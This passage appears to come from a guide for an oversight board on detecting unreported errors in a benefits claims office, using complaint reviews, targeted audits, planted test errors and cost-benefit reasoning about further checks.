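1. Read the year's escalations and every report that managers closed. In the troubled office this means 12 reports, which take less than a day. The board will see whether managers stopped reports they should have forwarded, and whether operators understood the criteria.

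2. Read the complaints that the office upheld. Suppose there are 400, each takes 15 minutes, and 40 reveal a reportable problem. The reader can stop after confirming 20, which would take about 50 hours. An office that averages 8 problems a year would have 20 or more only about once in 4,000 years, so this alone rules out the healthy office. A small number of such complaints would not prove that problems are rare, since overpaid claimants seldom complain.

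3. If complaints have not settled whether problems are common, audit the most error-prone claims. In the troubled office, 180 of the 240 problems arise in the 20,000 complex claims, so 333 complex files would contain an average of 3, as many as 1,500 ordinary files. If complex claims also account for three-quarters of the healthy office's problems, a clean result would favour the healthy office by the same 18 to 1. The work would take about 170 hours instead of 750, or more if complex files are slow to review. It would say nothing about simple claims, which the board could sample later.

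4. Plant 20 errors to see where reports are lost. If preparing each file takes two hours and processing it takes half an hour, the cost is about 50 hours. The test needs several months, so preparations should begin early. The complaints from the second step can supply realistic errors. A result of 1 in 20 reaching the board would rule out the healthy office but could not distinguish the middling office from the troubled one.

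5. Look for causes only at the step where reports disappear. If operators notice the planted errors but don't report them, a confidential survey can find out why. If they approve the errors, the board should spend its money on studying workload and the design of the screen instead.

A board that finds 20 problems in the complaints can skip the audit and use the planted errors next. Within about 110 hours of work, it would know that it was missing most problems and roughly where it was losing them.

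Whether a second audit is worth paying for depends on the harm that errors cause. Suppose 200 of the troubled office's problems cost claimants an average of €2,500 each, or €500,000 a year. If the board began with even odds that the office was troubled, a clean audit still leaves about a 5% chance that it is, and an expected loss of €26,000. A second audit at €50 an hour would cost €37,500, so it could wait until the next year. If the board had begun by thinking the office was three times as likely to be troubled as not, the chance after a clean audit would be 14% and the expected loss €71,000, so a second audit could be worth the money. In an office where a wrong decision could injure someone, a much lower chance of trouble would justify more checking.

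### When the signs disagree

The board should first work out whether the results conflict. Suppose the audit of 1,500 files finds nothing, but complaints reveal 40 problems. If those 40 were the only problems that year, a random sample of 1,500 would miss all of them about 61% of the time, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest an office with more problems than the healthy one but probably fewer than the troubled one.

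If complaints revealed 300 problems, a clean audit would be very unlikely, and the board should suspect that the reviewers missed some. To test this, the board could mix ten of the complaint files into the reviewers' next batch without saying which ones. If the reviewers approved most of the ten, either they miss the same problems as the operators or the files lack the evidence needed to see the error. In either case, the board should disregard the clean audit.

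Results from planted errors and audits can also conflict. If 15 of 20 planted errors reach the board but the audit finds 3 problems that nobody escalated, the planted errors may have been too easy to spot, or operators may have been more alert during the test. The board should compare the kinds of error it planted with the kinds the audit found. If it planted miscalculated payments and the audit found overlooked letters, both results could be right, and the next test should use overlooked letters.

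When survey answers contradict the software's records, the records are better evidence of what people did. For example, operators may say they report every serious error while the log shows dozens of large corrections and no reports. They may not be counting errors they fixed, so the board should show them a few of the corrections and ask why they did not report them.

Sometimes the signs conflict because teams within the office differ. Suppose 20 of the 30 teams work like the healthy office and 10 like the troubled one. About 52% of planted errors would reach the board, a rate that matches neither group. If the board looked only at this average, it might send everyone on a course, even though 20 teams need no help and the other 10 need something stronger. The board should split the evidence by manager, type of claim and workload before it accepts a middling result, and plant more errors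 if the groups are too small to compare.

If the money runs out before the board resolves a conflict, the board should assume it is missing problems, because wrongly concluding that there are few would leave claimants exposed to errors that nobody is fixing. It can start with inexpensive measures that make sense under either remaining explanation, such as showing the relevant policy clause beside each recommendation and reminding operators that they may report directly to the board.
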